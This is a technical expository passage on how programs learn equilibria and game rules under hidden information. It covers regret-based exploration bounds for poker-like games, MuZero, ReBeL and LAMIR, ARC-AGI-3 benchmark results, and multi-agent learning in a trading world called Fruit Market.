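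Low regret is enough to achieve this. Suppose that after many hands the first player's regret is 0.02 per hand and the second player's is 0.03. Regret compares a player with the best fixed strategy, so no strategy played against the second player's average strategy would earn more than 0.02 per hand above what the first player actually earned. The same holds for the second player with 0.03, so the two average strategies have a gap of at most 0.05. The average at each information set weights each past strategy by how likely the player's own moves under it were to lead there.

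### Why rarely reached decisions are hard to learn

Exp3 divides the payoff of an action by the probability of choosing it. In a game tree, the learner divides by the probability that its own moves lead to the information set and then to the action. This is called *importance weighting*. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker, holding a queen, checks half the time and calls a bet one time in five. The player's own moves then produce "check, then call" with probability 0.1, so the learner multiplies the loss it sees after that sequence by ten. It doesn't need to know the probability of the deal or of the opponent's bet, because both already occur in the data with their actual probabilities.

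The estimates are right on average but can be very noisy. For example, losing two chips might count as a loss of 1 and winning two as a loss of 0. If the player calls only one time in 500, the probability of "check, then call" is 0.001, and a single lost call is recorded as a loss of 1,000. Nearly all other hands are recorded as zero. The variance grows in proportion to one over the probability, so the learner needs a great many hands to judge a decision that its own moves rarely reach.

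Kozuno and colleagues use *implicit exploration*, which adds a small constant to the probability before dividing. With a constant of 0.02, the lost call counts as 1/0.021, or about 48, instead of 1,000. On average, the estimate is now only about 5% of the true loss, compared with 96% for an action with probability 0.5. The estimated losses of rare actions are therefore much too low, and the learner tries these actions more often than it otherwise would.

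After each hand, the learner adjusts its probabilities at the information sets it has just visited, much as Exp3 does, and passes the results of later decisions back to earlier ones. Kozuno and colleagues prove that the number of hands needed grows as

(X²A + Y²B)/ε²,

apart from logarithms and powers of the game's length. X and Y are the numbers of information sets of the two players, and A and B are the numbers of actions at each.

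### Balanced exploration

Squaring the number of information sets greatly increases the number of plays needed, because large games have many more information sets than actions. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, reduced the number of plays to about (XA + YB)/ε², where X and Y are the two players' numbers of information sets, A and B are their numbers of actions, and ε is the allowed distance from equilibrium.

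Their method relies on a *balanced exploration policy*, which chooses each action in proportion to the number of information sets that can follow it. Suppose a player first goes left or right. Going left always leads to the same second decision, while going right leads to one of nine, depending on chance. Choosing left and right equally often would reach the single decision on the left as often as the other nine combined, so the balanced policy goes left one time in ten.

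The balanced policy helps when the learner uses hands played in one way to judge a different strategy. The estimates are noisiest for actions that the strategy takes often but that were rarely taken in those hands. One measure of the noise starts with the probability of reaching a decision and taking an action there under the strategy, and divides it by the same probability under the policy that produced the hands. These ratios are then added up over all second decisions and their actions. When the learner collects hands by tossing a coin at every decision, the total is 4 for a strategy that always goes left and 36 for one that always goes right. With the balanced policy, the total is 20 for every strategy (ten information sets times two actions).

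A game has a separate balanced policy for each step, because the number of information sets that can follow an action depends on how far ahead one counts. In Kuhn poker, the balanced policy for the first player's second decision always starts with a check, because a bet never leads to a second decision.

Bai and colleagues use these policies in two ways. Their version of counterfactual regret minimization follows a balanced policy up to some step of the game and the current strategy after that. Their other method, which changes strategy by small steps as Kozuno's does, uses the balanced probabilities only to set the step size and the implicit-exploration constant separately at each information set. The learner takes smaller steps at information sets that even a balanced player would rarely reach, where each estimate is noisier.

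The balanced method improves on Kozuno's result because its regret bound grows more slowly with X. The bound has two parts: the regret from moving from a starting strategy that treats all actions alike to a good one, and the regret from acting on noisy estimates. In Kozuno's analysis both parts grow in proportion to X, so regret does too. In the balanced method only the first part does, and with the best step size regret grows as √X. The number of hands needed grows as the square of the regret, so it grows as X instead of X².

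Bai and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no method can do much better. Their proof uses a game that works like a slot machine with many arms. The player makes several choices in a row, then receives a reward that depends on the whole sequence. Each sequence acts as an arm, and the number of arms is roughly the number of pairs of information set and action the player has. Telling apart two arms whose average rewards differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² pulls, and pulling one arm gives no information about the others.

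### The count for Kuhn poker

Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions at each, so XA + YB = 24. For ε = 0.05, the formula gives 24/0.05² = 9,600 hands, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A player who knows the rules can compute the equilibrium without playing any hands.

The figure also depends on the scale of the payoffs. The theory assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, while Kuhn poker's run from −2 to 2, so 0.05 on the theory's scale is 0.2 chips, more than three times the value of the game. Reaching a gap of 0.05 chips takes sixteen times as many hands, or 153,600.

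Larger games need many more plays. The table applies the same formula to two other standard test games: Leduc poker, which has six cards and two betting rounds, and liar's dice, in which players bid on dice they cannot all see.

| Game | Pairs of information set and action, both players | Hands for ε = 0.05, before constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 24 | 9,600 |
| Leduc poker | 2,184 | 873,600 |
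| Liar's dice | 49,140 | 19.7 million |

The formula is linear in the number of information sets, but that number can grow exponentially with the length of the game. Suppose a player chooses between two actions at each of twenty steps and sees one of two signals after each choice. With perfect recall, the last step alone has 4¹⁹ information sets, about 275 billion. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) notes that even a single agent with no opponents may need exponentially many samples to learn a nearly optimal policy if it cannot see the full state.

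### What the learner must know in advance

Balanced exploration requires the learner to know, before it starts playing, how many information sets can follow each action. Bai and colleagues consider this a mild requirement. The learner needs only the shape of its own tree, not the payoffs or probabilities, and a program can find that shape in one pass through the game. But that pass requires the rules or a simulator, and a player who learns the game only by playing it has neither.

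In *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022) studied how much this knowledge reduces the number of plays needed. For games in which the number of actions varies between information sets, they proved a sharper lower bound of H(XA + YB)/ε², where H is the length of the game. The extra H comes from games in which one early choice fixes the reward at every later step, so a mistake loses H times as much reward. One of their methods uses the shape of the tree and matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

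Their other method starts without knowing the game's shape and estimates, hand by hand, how often chance and the opponent lead to each information set. It counts each visit as one divided by the probability of the learner's own moves. As the total for an information set grows, the learner takes smaller steps there. This method needs more plays by a factor of H and some logarithms, which is a small increase. In Kuhn poker, where a player decides at most twice, H is 2.

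| Method | What the learner must know in advance | Hands needed, apart from constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | All the rules | None |
| Fiegel and colleagues, balanced | Which information sets can follow each action | H(XA + YB)/ε² |
| Bai and colleagues, small steps | Which information sets can follow each action | H³(XA + YB)/ε² |
| Fiegel and colleagues, adaptive | The moves available at each information set it reaches | H²(XA + YB)/ε² |
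| Kozuno and colleagues | The moves available at each information set it reaches, and rough limits on A, B and H | H²(X²A + Y²B)/ε² |

The adaptive method also uses the total number of actions to set its step size, but it can start from a guess and double it when necessary, which increases the number of plays needed by only a constant factor.

A learner could instead estimate the whole game, including the parts it never sees, and then solve the estimate. Bai and colleagues report that one method of this kind needs about S²AB/ε² hands. S is the number of underlying positions, each of which includes both players' cards, and may be far larger than X or Y.

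Fiegel and colleagues tested the methods on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice. All performed about equally well, with the adaptive method a little behind and a modified version of it slightly ahead on average. But the researchers had first searched for the best step size for each method in each game. With the step sizes that the theory recommends, the methods did hardly better than their worst-case bounds. The formulas in the table don't include the hands played during this search, which takes many complete training runs. Someone who can play an unknown game only once, for stakes, can't run such a search.

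### Playing well while learning

All these results are about the average of the strategies the players used, which the program computes at the end. The strategies themselves may never settle near an equilibrium. This matters if the players care about their results while they learn, and also in large games, where a neural network represents the strategy and there is no known simple way to average a series of networks.

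Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, asked how fast the strategies actually played can approach equilibrium if neither player sees the other's moves. They considered games in which each player makes a single choice. In the example below, each cell gives the probability that player 1 loses the round.

| | Player 2 picks left | Player 2 picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Game A, player 1 picks top** | 7/12 | 5/12 |
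| **Game B, player 1 picks top** | 9/12 | 3/12 |
| **Either game, player 1 picks bottom** | 4/12 | 8/12 |

In both games, player 2 should pick left half the time. Player 1 should pick top with probability 2/3 in game A and 2/5 in game B, and so needs to find out which game it is. But when player 2 picks left half the time, player 1 loses exactly half the time in either game, whatever they do. Player 1 can learn which game it is only while player 2 deviates from this strategy. If both players must play better and better, player 1 learns less and less from each play.

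As a result, the gap of the strategies actually played cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/4) over T rounds, while the gap of the average strategies shrinks as T^(−1/2). Halving the gap therefore takes at least sixteen times as many rounds for the strategies played, compared with four times as many for the averages. This limit does not apply if player 1 can see player 2's moves, because player 1 can then estimate each cell of the table separately.

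A year later, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) presented a method that reaches this limit at every moment, without knowing the number of rounds in advance, in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. It adds a penalty that grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero, so the learner never drops an action completely, and it weakens the penalty as play goes on. The same rate holds for games with several moves and hidden information. The method takes a lot of computation because it updates the whole tree after every hand, and the constants in its guarantee are large.

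Rare decisions slow learning even more for someone outside the game who wants to learn the players' payoffs. In the tests by Yorulmaz and Başar, a mediator offers payments and watches how the players respond. If play reaches an information set in a fraction ρ of hands, the length of each test grows as 1/ρ², so a decision that comes up one time in a hundred takes 10,000 times as many hands as one that comes up every time. The factor is 10,000, rather than the 100 that counting visits would suggest, because a no-regret player's total mistakes may grow as the square root of the number of hands, and all of them may fall in the few hands that matter to the mediator.

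### Games whose state both players can see

Markov games are not represented as trees, and play can return to the same state. In their usual form both players see the state, so the only hidden information is the other player's simultaneous move. Guarantees for these games therefore do not apply to poker.

*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies posterior sampling to zero-sum Markov games with unknown payoffs and unknown probabilities of moving between states. The player draws a possible game at the start of each episode and plays their part of an equilibrium of that game until the episode ends.

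Yueh and colleagues show that this works even against an arbitrary opponent. Averaged over the prior, the game drawn has the same value as the true game. In the game drawn, the player's strategy guarantees at least that value against any opponent, including the actual one. The player can fall short only if the game drawn differs from the true game in what happens when these two strategies meet. The player then observes what happens, so each episode helps correct the errors that mattered in it.

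Over K episodes, the expected total shortfall from the equilibrium value is at most

37 · HS · √(ABHK · log(SABHK)),

where S is now the number of states, H the number of steps in an episode, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. In a game with ten states, ten steps and two actions for each player, this bound is uninformative for roughly the first 30 million episodes, because until then it exceeds the largest shortfall possible. Yueh and colleagues also tested the method on a grid where a predator chases its prey. Its regret per episode fell as the theory predicts, and it competed well with a standard learning rule.

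Both players must see each other's actions. Yueh and colleagues compare their result with an earlier method that does not need this. That method's total regret grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K, like that of the 1995 version of Exp3. The guarantee also holds only on average over the prior, so the player must start with a prior that covers the true game.

### Opponents who change

Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best fixed strategy, which is a poor standard if the opponent's play changes. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker folds too often for 5,000 hands and then calls every bet for the next 5,000. Bluffing with the jack is right only in the first half, so no fixed strategy is good in both.

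*Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* (Pasteris, Savani and Turocy, 2026) compares the learner with the best sequence of strategies that has K phases. The method resembles the balanced one, but after every hand the learner also mixes a tiny share of uniformly random play into its strategy at each information set it has just visited. In the example, with the best setting, the share is two parts in 10,000. Without this mixing, an action that did badly for 5,000 hands might become so unlikely that the learner would take very long to return to it.

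With the right share, the regret bound grows as √K, so the bound for a comparison with two phases is about 1.4 times the bound for one. The learner must know the shape of its tree but not the payoffs. The opponent may change its play in any way, but only according to a plan fixed in advance, so the theorem does not cover an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who copies the learner's last move. *Policy regret* accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to different play, and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies it to games where players see only part of the state, a case it describes as considerably more challenging.

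The same three researchers also studied a learner that doesn't see its own results exactly. In *Differential Privacy in the Extensive-Form Bandit Problem* (2026), a server tells many users how to play, one game each, and the users add random noise to their reports so that nobody can infer what happened in a particular game. The regret bound is inversely proportional to the privacy parameter, which is smaller when privacy is stronger. Halving the parameter doubles the bound, so the server needs four times as many games for the same bound on regret per game. Here too the learner has to know the game tree.

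### More players, or payoffs that do not cancel

In two-player zero-sum games, each player can average their own past strategies separately, and the averages form an equilibrium. This fails in other games. Suppose the two friends went to Bach together in half of the past weeks and to Stravinsky together in the other half, earning 2 each on average. If each friend now plays the average of their own past choices, each picks either concert with equal probability, independently of the other. They then miss each other half the time and earn 1 each on average.

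A learner can keep the coordination by picking one past hand at random and having everyone play the strategies they used in it. Bai and colleagues prove that if every player runs one of their balanced methods, the result is close to a *normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random device picks everyone's strategies and no player gains on average by committing to a different strategy before the game starts. With the small-step method, the number of hands needed grows as the largest XA among the players, divided by ε², so adding another player with the same XA hardly raises it. With their version of counterfactual regret minimization, the number also grows in proportion to the number of players, because the players take turns exploring.

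This is a much weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a device picks one of the three moves at random and tells both players to make it. Every round is a draw. A player who decides in advance to ignore the device and always play rock also averages zero, so the condition holds. But a player who is told to play rock knows that the opponent will play rock, and can win by playing paper.

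Learning theorists accept weaker conditions partly because of computing time. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* notes that finding a Nash equilibrium is "PPAD-hard" even in single-round games, which means that researchers expect no fast method to exist even when all the payoffs are known. The paper studies an easier class, called potential games, in which one common quantity tracks every player's gain from changing strategy.

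Nash equilibrium remains a possible target in very small games. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) studies two-player Markov games in which the players' interests may partly coincide. The learner controls both players while it explores. It knows the states, the payoffs and which transitions between states are possible, so the only unknown rules are the transition probabilities.

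The learner keeps a set of all the probabilities that fit its data and steers play towards combinations of state and actions it has seen too rarely. Once the set is small enough, it searches for strategies that form an approximate equilibrium under every member of the set. If it finds them, they are also an approximate equilibrium of the true game, provided the set contains the true probabilities, which is very likely. If it finds none, it reports that the game has no exact equilibrium in which the players' choices depend only on the current state, as is the case for some Markov games.

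He and Parker tested this on six small games. One with four states, four combinations of actions and three steps took 5.9 million sampled episodes. Their method needed 43 million episodes in a game that rewards the players only after a series of coordinated moves, compared with 730 million for uniformly random play, but the two needed almost the same number in a game about merging traffic. In all ten runs of one game, the learner correctly reported that there was no equilibrium. In another game without an exact equilibrium, it always returned an approximate one, which is also correct because every finite game of this kind has approximate equilibria.

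## Can a program learn the rules of a game with hidden information and plan with them?

Most methods that approach equilibrium through repeated play learn a strategy directly, without working out the rules. A learner can instead use its results to build a model of the game, then compute good play from the model as it would from the real rules. R-max does this with a table that has an entry for every pair of actions in every state. Chess has too many positions for a table, so researchers train neural networks to predict what a move will lead to.

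### Learning chess and Go without the rules

AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned by self-play to beat any human at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). When it looked ahead, it used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules with a learned model for all three tasks. Their program, MuZero, has three functions, each computed by a neural network.

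1. The *representation function* turns the recent positions into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
2. The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible move, and gives the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of the final result.

To choose a move in a board game, MuZero simulates 800 continuations, following the promising ones more often. In training, it takes a position from a finished game and applies the dynamics function to the next five moves of that game. It then adjusts the networks to bring their predictions closer to the actual result and to the moves its search recommended. The hidden states don't have to resemble a chessboard, as long as the predictions are good.

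MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It still matched AlphaZero at Go when both programs searched for ten seconds a move, a hundred times as long as in training, so errors in the learned model did not build up much over longer searches. On 57 Atari video games, MuZero set new records for mean and median score. Looking ahead helped less in these games, and the gains stopped at about 100 continuations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

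MuZero does receive some help. It can check which moves are legal in the real position, though not in the positions it simulates. For chess, the designers also gave it the last 100 positions, compared with eight in Go, because it could not otherwise predict some draws, which they could only know from the rules. It also needs a great deal of play. In its main Atari test it trained on 20 billion frames of each game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play.

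It also assumes that a move has only one possible result, which excludes dice and shuffled cards. Schrittwieser and colleagues add in a footnote that their method does not directly address games such as poker.

### Why this search fails when cards are hidden

MuZero's search gives each position a single value, but when information is hidden, the value of a move can depend on how often the player makes it. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stake rises from one point to two whenever either player picks scissors. In equilibrium, each player picks rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and every move has an average payoff of zero.

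A program that looks one move ahead and uses these equilibrium values gets zero for all three moves, so it has no reason to prefer the right mixture to always playing rock. But rock is worth zero only if the player doesn't pick it too often. An opponent who noticed the program always playing rock would play paper and win a point every round.

The search must also cover positions that the player knows are not the real one. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, explain this with a poker player who holds two kings. If the search covers only deals in which the player has those kings, the simulated opponent in effect knows about them too.

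This mistake leads to bad play in Kuhn poker. Suppose a program playing second holds the jack, and the first player has checked. The first player must have the queen or the king, and the program searches just those two positions. Because the program holds the jack in both, the imagined first player can safely call every bet. Bluffing then loses two chips and checking loses one, so the program never bluffs. When the program holds the king, the imagined opponent always folds, and betting seems to gain nothing over checking.

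In equilibrium, the second player bluffs with the jack one time in three, so the first player sometimes has to call with the queen. If the second player is a program that never bluffs, the first player can always check, fold the queen to any bet, and break even on average instead of losing 1/18 of a chip per hand.

A sound search therefore starts from the *public state*, everything that all players have seen. After a check in Kuhn poker, six deals are consistent with the public state, and in four of them the second player does not have the jack. The program must work out what it would do with each of the three cards, then use the part of the strategy for the card it actually has. This takes much more computation in larger games. Before the first bet in two-player Texas hold'em, a player who has seen their own two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands, but about 1.6 million pairs of hands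 are consistent with the public state.

### ReBeL, which needs the rules

Brown and colleagues dealt with hidden information by converting the game of imperfect information, the form to which Harsanyi had reduced games of incomplete information, into one of perfect information.

In a modified card game, each player has one card from a pack of 52, but only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with every card they might have. The referee looks at the player's real card and picks an action with the announced probabilities. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the player holds each card. Nobody has private information, and Brown and colleagues point out that the strategy is the same as in the ordinary game, where players see their own cards.

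A position in this new game consists of the public events so far and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for taking each of three actions with each of 52 cards. Their program, ReBeL, learns from self-play how much such positions are worth and searches from them. They prove that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. It also beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

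Brown and colleagues assume that the rules and the players' strategies are common knowledge. They show how to drop the assumption about strategies when their program, ReBeL, plays a real opponent, but they keep the assumption about rules. ReBeL needs the rules to list the hands a player could have and to work out where each action leads.

### A learned model for both players

Kubíček and Lisý's method, LAMIR, combines MuZero's learned model with a search over public states. Its main test game is a version of Goofspiel.

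Each player has cards numbered from 1 to *N* and can use each card only once. In every round the dealer shows a prize card, starting with the highest, and each player secretly bids one of their cards. The higher bid wins the prize, and if the bids tie, neither player wins it. Each player learns who won but not what the other bid.

Suppose *N* is 5 and player 1 wins the first round with a 3. Player 1 knows that player 2 bid 1 or 2, so two positions are possible. The public state includes only the fact that player 1 bid higher, which is consistent with ten positions.

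LAMIR needs a model that can follow all ten, and it learns three functions for this.

- The representation function turns one player's information set into a list of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes the lists for both players and a move by each. It gives both players' next lists, the reward, and whether the game is over.
- The legal-action function gives the moves available to a player.

MuZero uses one list of numbers for the whole position, while LAMIR uses one for each player because the players know different things. MuZero's hidden states also don't need to have any particular meaning, whereas LAMIR's training pushes each predicted list towards the one that the representation function gives for the player's real next information set.

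In Goofspiel with five cards, a player has at most 30 information sets in any public state, and a program can search them all. With fifteen cards, some public states are consistent with more than 10¹⁸ positions. LAMIR therefore limits each player to *L* representative information sets per public state, with *L* = 20 in the large games. One network proposes the representatives and another assigns each real information set to the closest representative. Closeness depends on features that Kubíček and Lisý choose, such as the legal moves or the probability a simpler policy gives each move.

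Grouping information sets makes the program lose information about earlier play. In five-card Goofspiel, suppose a player wins the first round and loses the second. Bidding 4 then 3 leaves the same cards as bidding 3 then 4, so a program that groups information sets by legal moves treats the two cases as the same. But only the player who bid 3 then 4 can be sure that the opponent's 5 is gone, because only a 5 beats a 4.

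During play, LAMIR chooses each move as follows.

1. It starts with the representatives of both players in the current public state.
2. It uses the dynamics and legal-action functions to work out where every pair of moves leads, usually one round ahead.
3. At the end of this small tree, each player picks one of ten versions of the simpler policy to follow for the rest of the game. A network estimates the result of each of the hundred combinations.
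4. It runs 1,000 rounds of an improved version of counterfactual regret minimization on the small tree.
5. It plays the resulting strategy for the representative of its own information set. In the next round it searches again, using values from this search so that the two strategies fit together.

The third step deals with the problem in rock-paper-scissors. The opponent in the search can respond in several ways to a predictable player, so the search can benefit from mixing its moves.

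### How well LAMIR plays

The simpler policy comes from Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), a learning method without look-ahead that had already produced an expert-level player of the board game Stratego. Kubíček and Lisý first compared the two methods on five-card Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo, games small enough that they could calculate exploitability. In Oshi-Zumo, players secretly bid coins to push a fighter towards the other's end of a board.

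With enough representatives, LAMIR was less exploitable than RNaD after the same 100,000 training games. With 30 representatives in five-card Goofspiel, its model matched the real game one for one, and the remaining exploitability came mostly from errors in the predicted rewards. In Oshi-Zumo, the largest public state has 625 information sets, but five representatives were enough when LAMIR grouped the information sets by legal moves. In five-card Goofspiel, LAMIR did worse than RNaD when it grouped them only by RNaD's strategy.

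For larger games, both methods trained on three million games each and then played against each other. The table shows how often LAMIR won.

| Game | Grouping by legal moves | Grouping by RNaD's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 10 cards | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | 60.7% | 58.3% |
| Goofspiel, 15 cards | 80.5% | 61.8% |

An earlier program with a similar search had the rules but won only 52% of its thirteen-card games against RNaD, probably because nearly all the public states were too large for it to search. The results are good evidence that looking ahead in a learned model improves play, but weaker evidence that LAMIR plays close to equilibrium in large games, because nobody can calculate its exploitability there and RNaD was the only opponent. The 80% result also depends on how LAMIR groups information sets.

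LAMIR can't simply use many more representatives, because the number of end points in its search grows with the square of their number. With 20 representatives, 15 possible bids and 10 versions of the policy for each player, the search can have up to nine million end points. Forgetting also weakens the theory, because counterfactual regret minimization has a general guarantee of reaching equilibrium only for players with perfect recall. The guarantee extends to the grouped versions of Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo, but not to those of Battleship, Stratego or chess with hidden pieces.

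### What LAMIR still receives

Kubíček and Lisý suggest using LAMIR to make computer opponents for a video game whose source code is unavailable, or for a game whose designer keeps changing the rules. Either way, the program would need a way to play complete games and record what each side saw. During training, a simulator gives LAMIR the public state and both players' information sets and legal moves at every step. When it plays, LAMIR has only its own information set and its learned model.

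The person at the screen with two buttons would need much more help to use this method. They would have to see the other player's card after every hand, even after a fold, and be told which facts were public.

LAMIR also can't model chance events, which is why the Goofspiel prizes always come in the same order. To test it on Leduc poker, Kubíček and Lisý used the real rules to deal the cards during play. It beat RNaD with five representatives for the six information sets in each public state, but did worse with fewer. They leave chance for later work, and note that a successor to MuZero already handles it in games of perfect information.

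The restriction matters especially for incomplete information, because a Harsanyi transformation adds a chance move at the start of the game. LAMIR as it stands therefore cannot learn a transformed game. It can learn a fixed set of rules it has not been given, but not a game whose players are unsure which rules apply.

### Games without instructions

MuZero and LAMIR learn one game at a time from a very large number of plays. Researchers are also testing whether AI systems can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game within a single session. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, presents 135 short computer games made for this purpose.

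The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press some of five keys, click on a cell, or undo the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or what the goal is, and AI models learn little more from the official prompt than that they are playing a game and should win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that a player needs only basic concepts such as objects, shapes, gravity, and the idea that some things pursue goals.

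Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two of them finished on first sight. Random play is supposed to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

The score for each level is the human baseline's number of actions divided by the AI's, with the result squared. The baseline is a good but not exceptional tester, and the AI's total includes actions used to explore. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Thinking between moves does not count as an action.

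When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later, 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September, and 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

### Remembering the rules

These scores depend heavily on what a model can carry over from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can keep only the notes it writes. In another setup, the provider's software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. Later models also score lower in the standard setup than their highest result, by about 17 to 48 points. The standard scores for the other three models in the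 table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The same thing happened with a weaker model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving and condensing GPT-5.6's reasoning tripled its score. With those changes, the model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

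Memory matters so much because the rules are unknown. A chess program knows the rules, so it can find a good move from the current board with little need for the earlier moves. A player in an ARC-AGI-3 game has to learn the rules from earlier moves, so it needs its belief about the rules as well as the current state. A model that loses its reasoning between moves loses part of that belief.

Several of the successful systems write the rules down. GPT-6 Astra described the games as short logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

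In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have language models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything that has happened so far, and plan moves by running it. GPT-5.6 scored 95% on the 25 public games with this method and 13% without it. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers replayed every game that scored below 80 with the model at a higher setting and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the ones that ARC Prize keeps private.

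Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a smaller open model in a competition for programs that run without internet access. The model uses short series of actions to test its guesses about a game, and saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can read later. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard, although Frieder did not train it on the test games or give it a learned method of exploring.

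These systems need far less play than MuZero because they start with a lot of knowledge. Language models have learned from text what games are usually like, and ARC-AGI-3's designers built its games from a few ideas that people already have. In Savage's terms, the player doesn't have the list of possible rules but has a good idea of what kinds of rules might be on it.

### Whether anyone else is playing

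Each ARC-AGI-3 game has only one player, and the grid changes only when that player acts. Some objects may behave as if they had goals, and the player may have to predict what they do, but their behaviour is part of the rules the designers wrote. Some games may keep part of their state off the screen, so the player can have both incomplete and imperfect information. But no opponent has private information or tries to guess what the player knows, so the player never needs to reason about public states or bluff.

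Without an opponent, rules are also easier to test. ARC Prize checks its games by replaying recorded moves and confirming that they lead to the same result. If a program guesses that a key moves a block left, but pressing it moves the block right, the guess is wrong.

In the two-button version of Kuhn poker, the same button sometimes earns two chips and sometimes loses two, because the cards change and the opponent randomises. Even a player who had guessed the rules would learn slowly how the opponent plays. To estimate that the second player bluffs with the jack one time in three, with a typical error of five percentage points, the first player needs about 90 hands in which the opponent has the jack. That takes about 270 hands if the first player checks every time and sees the opponent's card after each hand, but in a real game a player who folds doesn't see it.

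## What happens when many learning agents share a world whose rules none of them knows?

A game in ARC-AGI-3 responds to a key in the same way every time. When several learners share a game, they all change their behaviour as they learn, so an action that once brought no reward may later bring a high one because another learner has learned how to respond to it. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn under these conditions.

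Some researchers in this field use both of Harsanyi's terms for the same game. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) write that their game has imperfect information because each player has private information, as in poker. They say it also has incomplete information, "lacking common knowledge of the rules", and cite Harsanyi's 1967 paper. Johanson and colleagues, two of whom (Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo) also worked on the 2020 paper, repeat the statement almost word for word.

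### What the agents are not told

Both studies model their worlds as *partially observable Markov games*, which add an observation function to an ordinary Markov game. This function determines what each player sees in each state. Information is imperfect because each player sees only part of the state, but nothing in the model itself makes it incomplete. The researchers know all the rules because they wrote the program, but they give the agents none of them. Each agent gets only its own observations, its own rewards and a set of actions whose effects it has to find out.

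### Fruit Market

In Fruit Market, a world built by Johanson and colleagues, ten players move among apple trees and banana trees for 1,000 steps. Five are Apple Farmers and five are Banana Farmers. An Apple Farmer on a ripe apple tree always picks two apples on the next step, but on a ripe banana tree it has only a 5% chance per step of picking two bananas. It earns 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For Banana Farmers, these numbers are reversed.

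A player sees a patch of 15 by 15 tiles, the fruit it carries, its hunger, its own trade offer, the offers of players within four tiles, its last action and its latest reward. Of its 28 actions, seven are for moving or standing still, two are for eating, and nineteen are for making or cancelling offers such as "one apple for two bananas". When two players within four tiles of each other have compatible offers, the program swaps their fruit.

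Nobody tells the agents what the actions do, which fruit they prefer, which kind of farmer they are, or that the other coloured squares are players with their own aims. Each agent is a separate neural network that starts with random settings and learns only from its own experience. Johanson's team trained populations of sixteen agents for an average of 800 million steps each.

Agents benefit from discovering trade. An Apple Farmer on a banana tree waits twenty steps on average for two bananas, which are worth 16, but it could pick two apples in one step and swap them for two bananas. Even at the worst exchange rate the game allows, three apples for one banana, an apple is worth 2.67 when traded and 1 when eaten.

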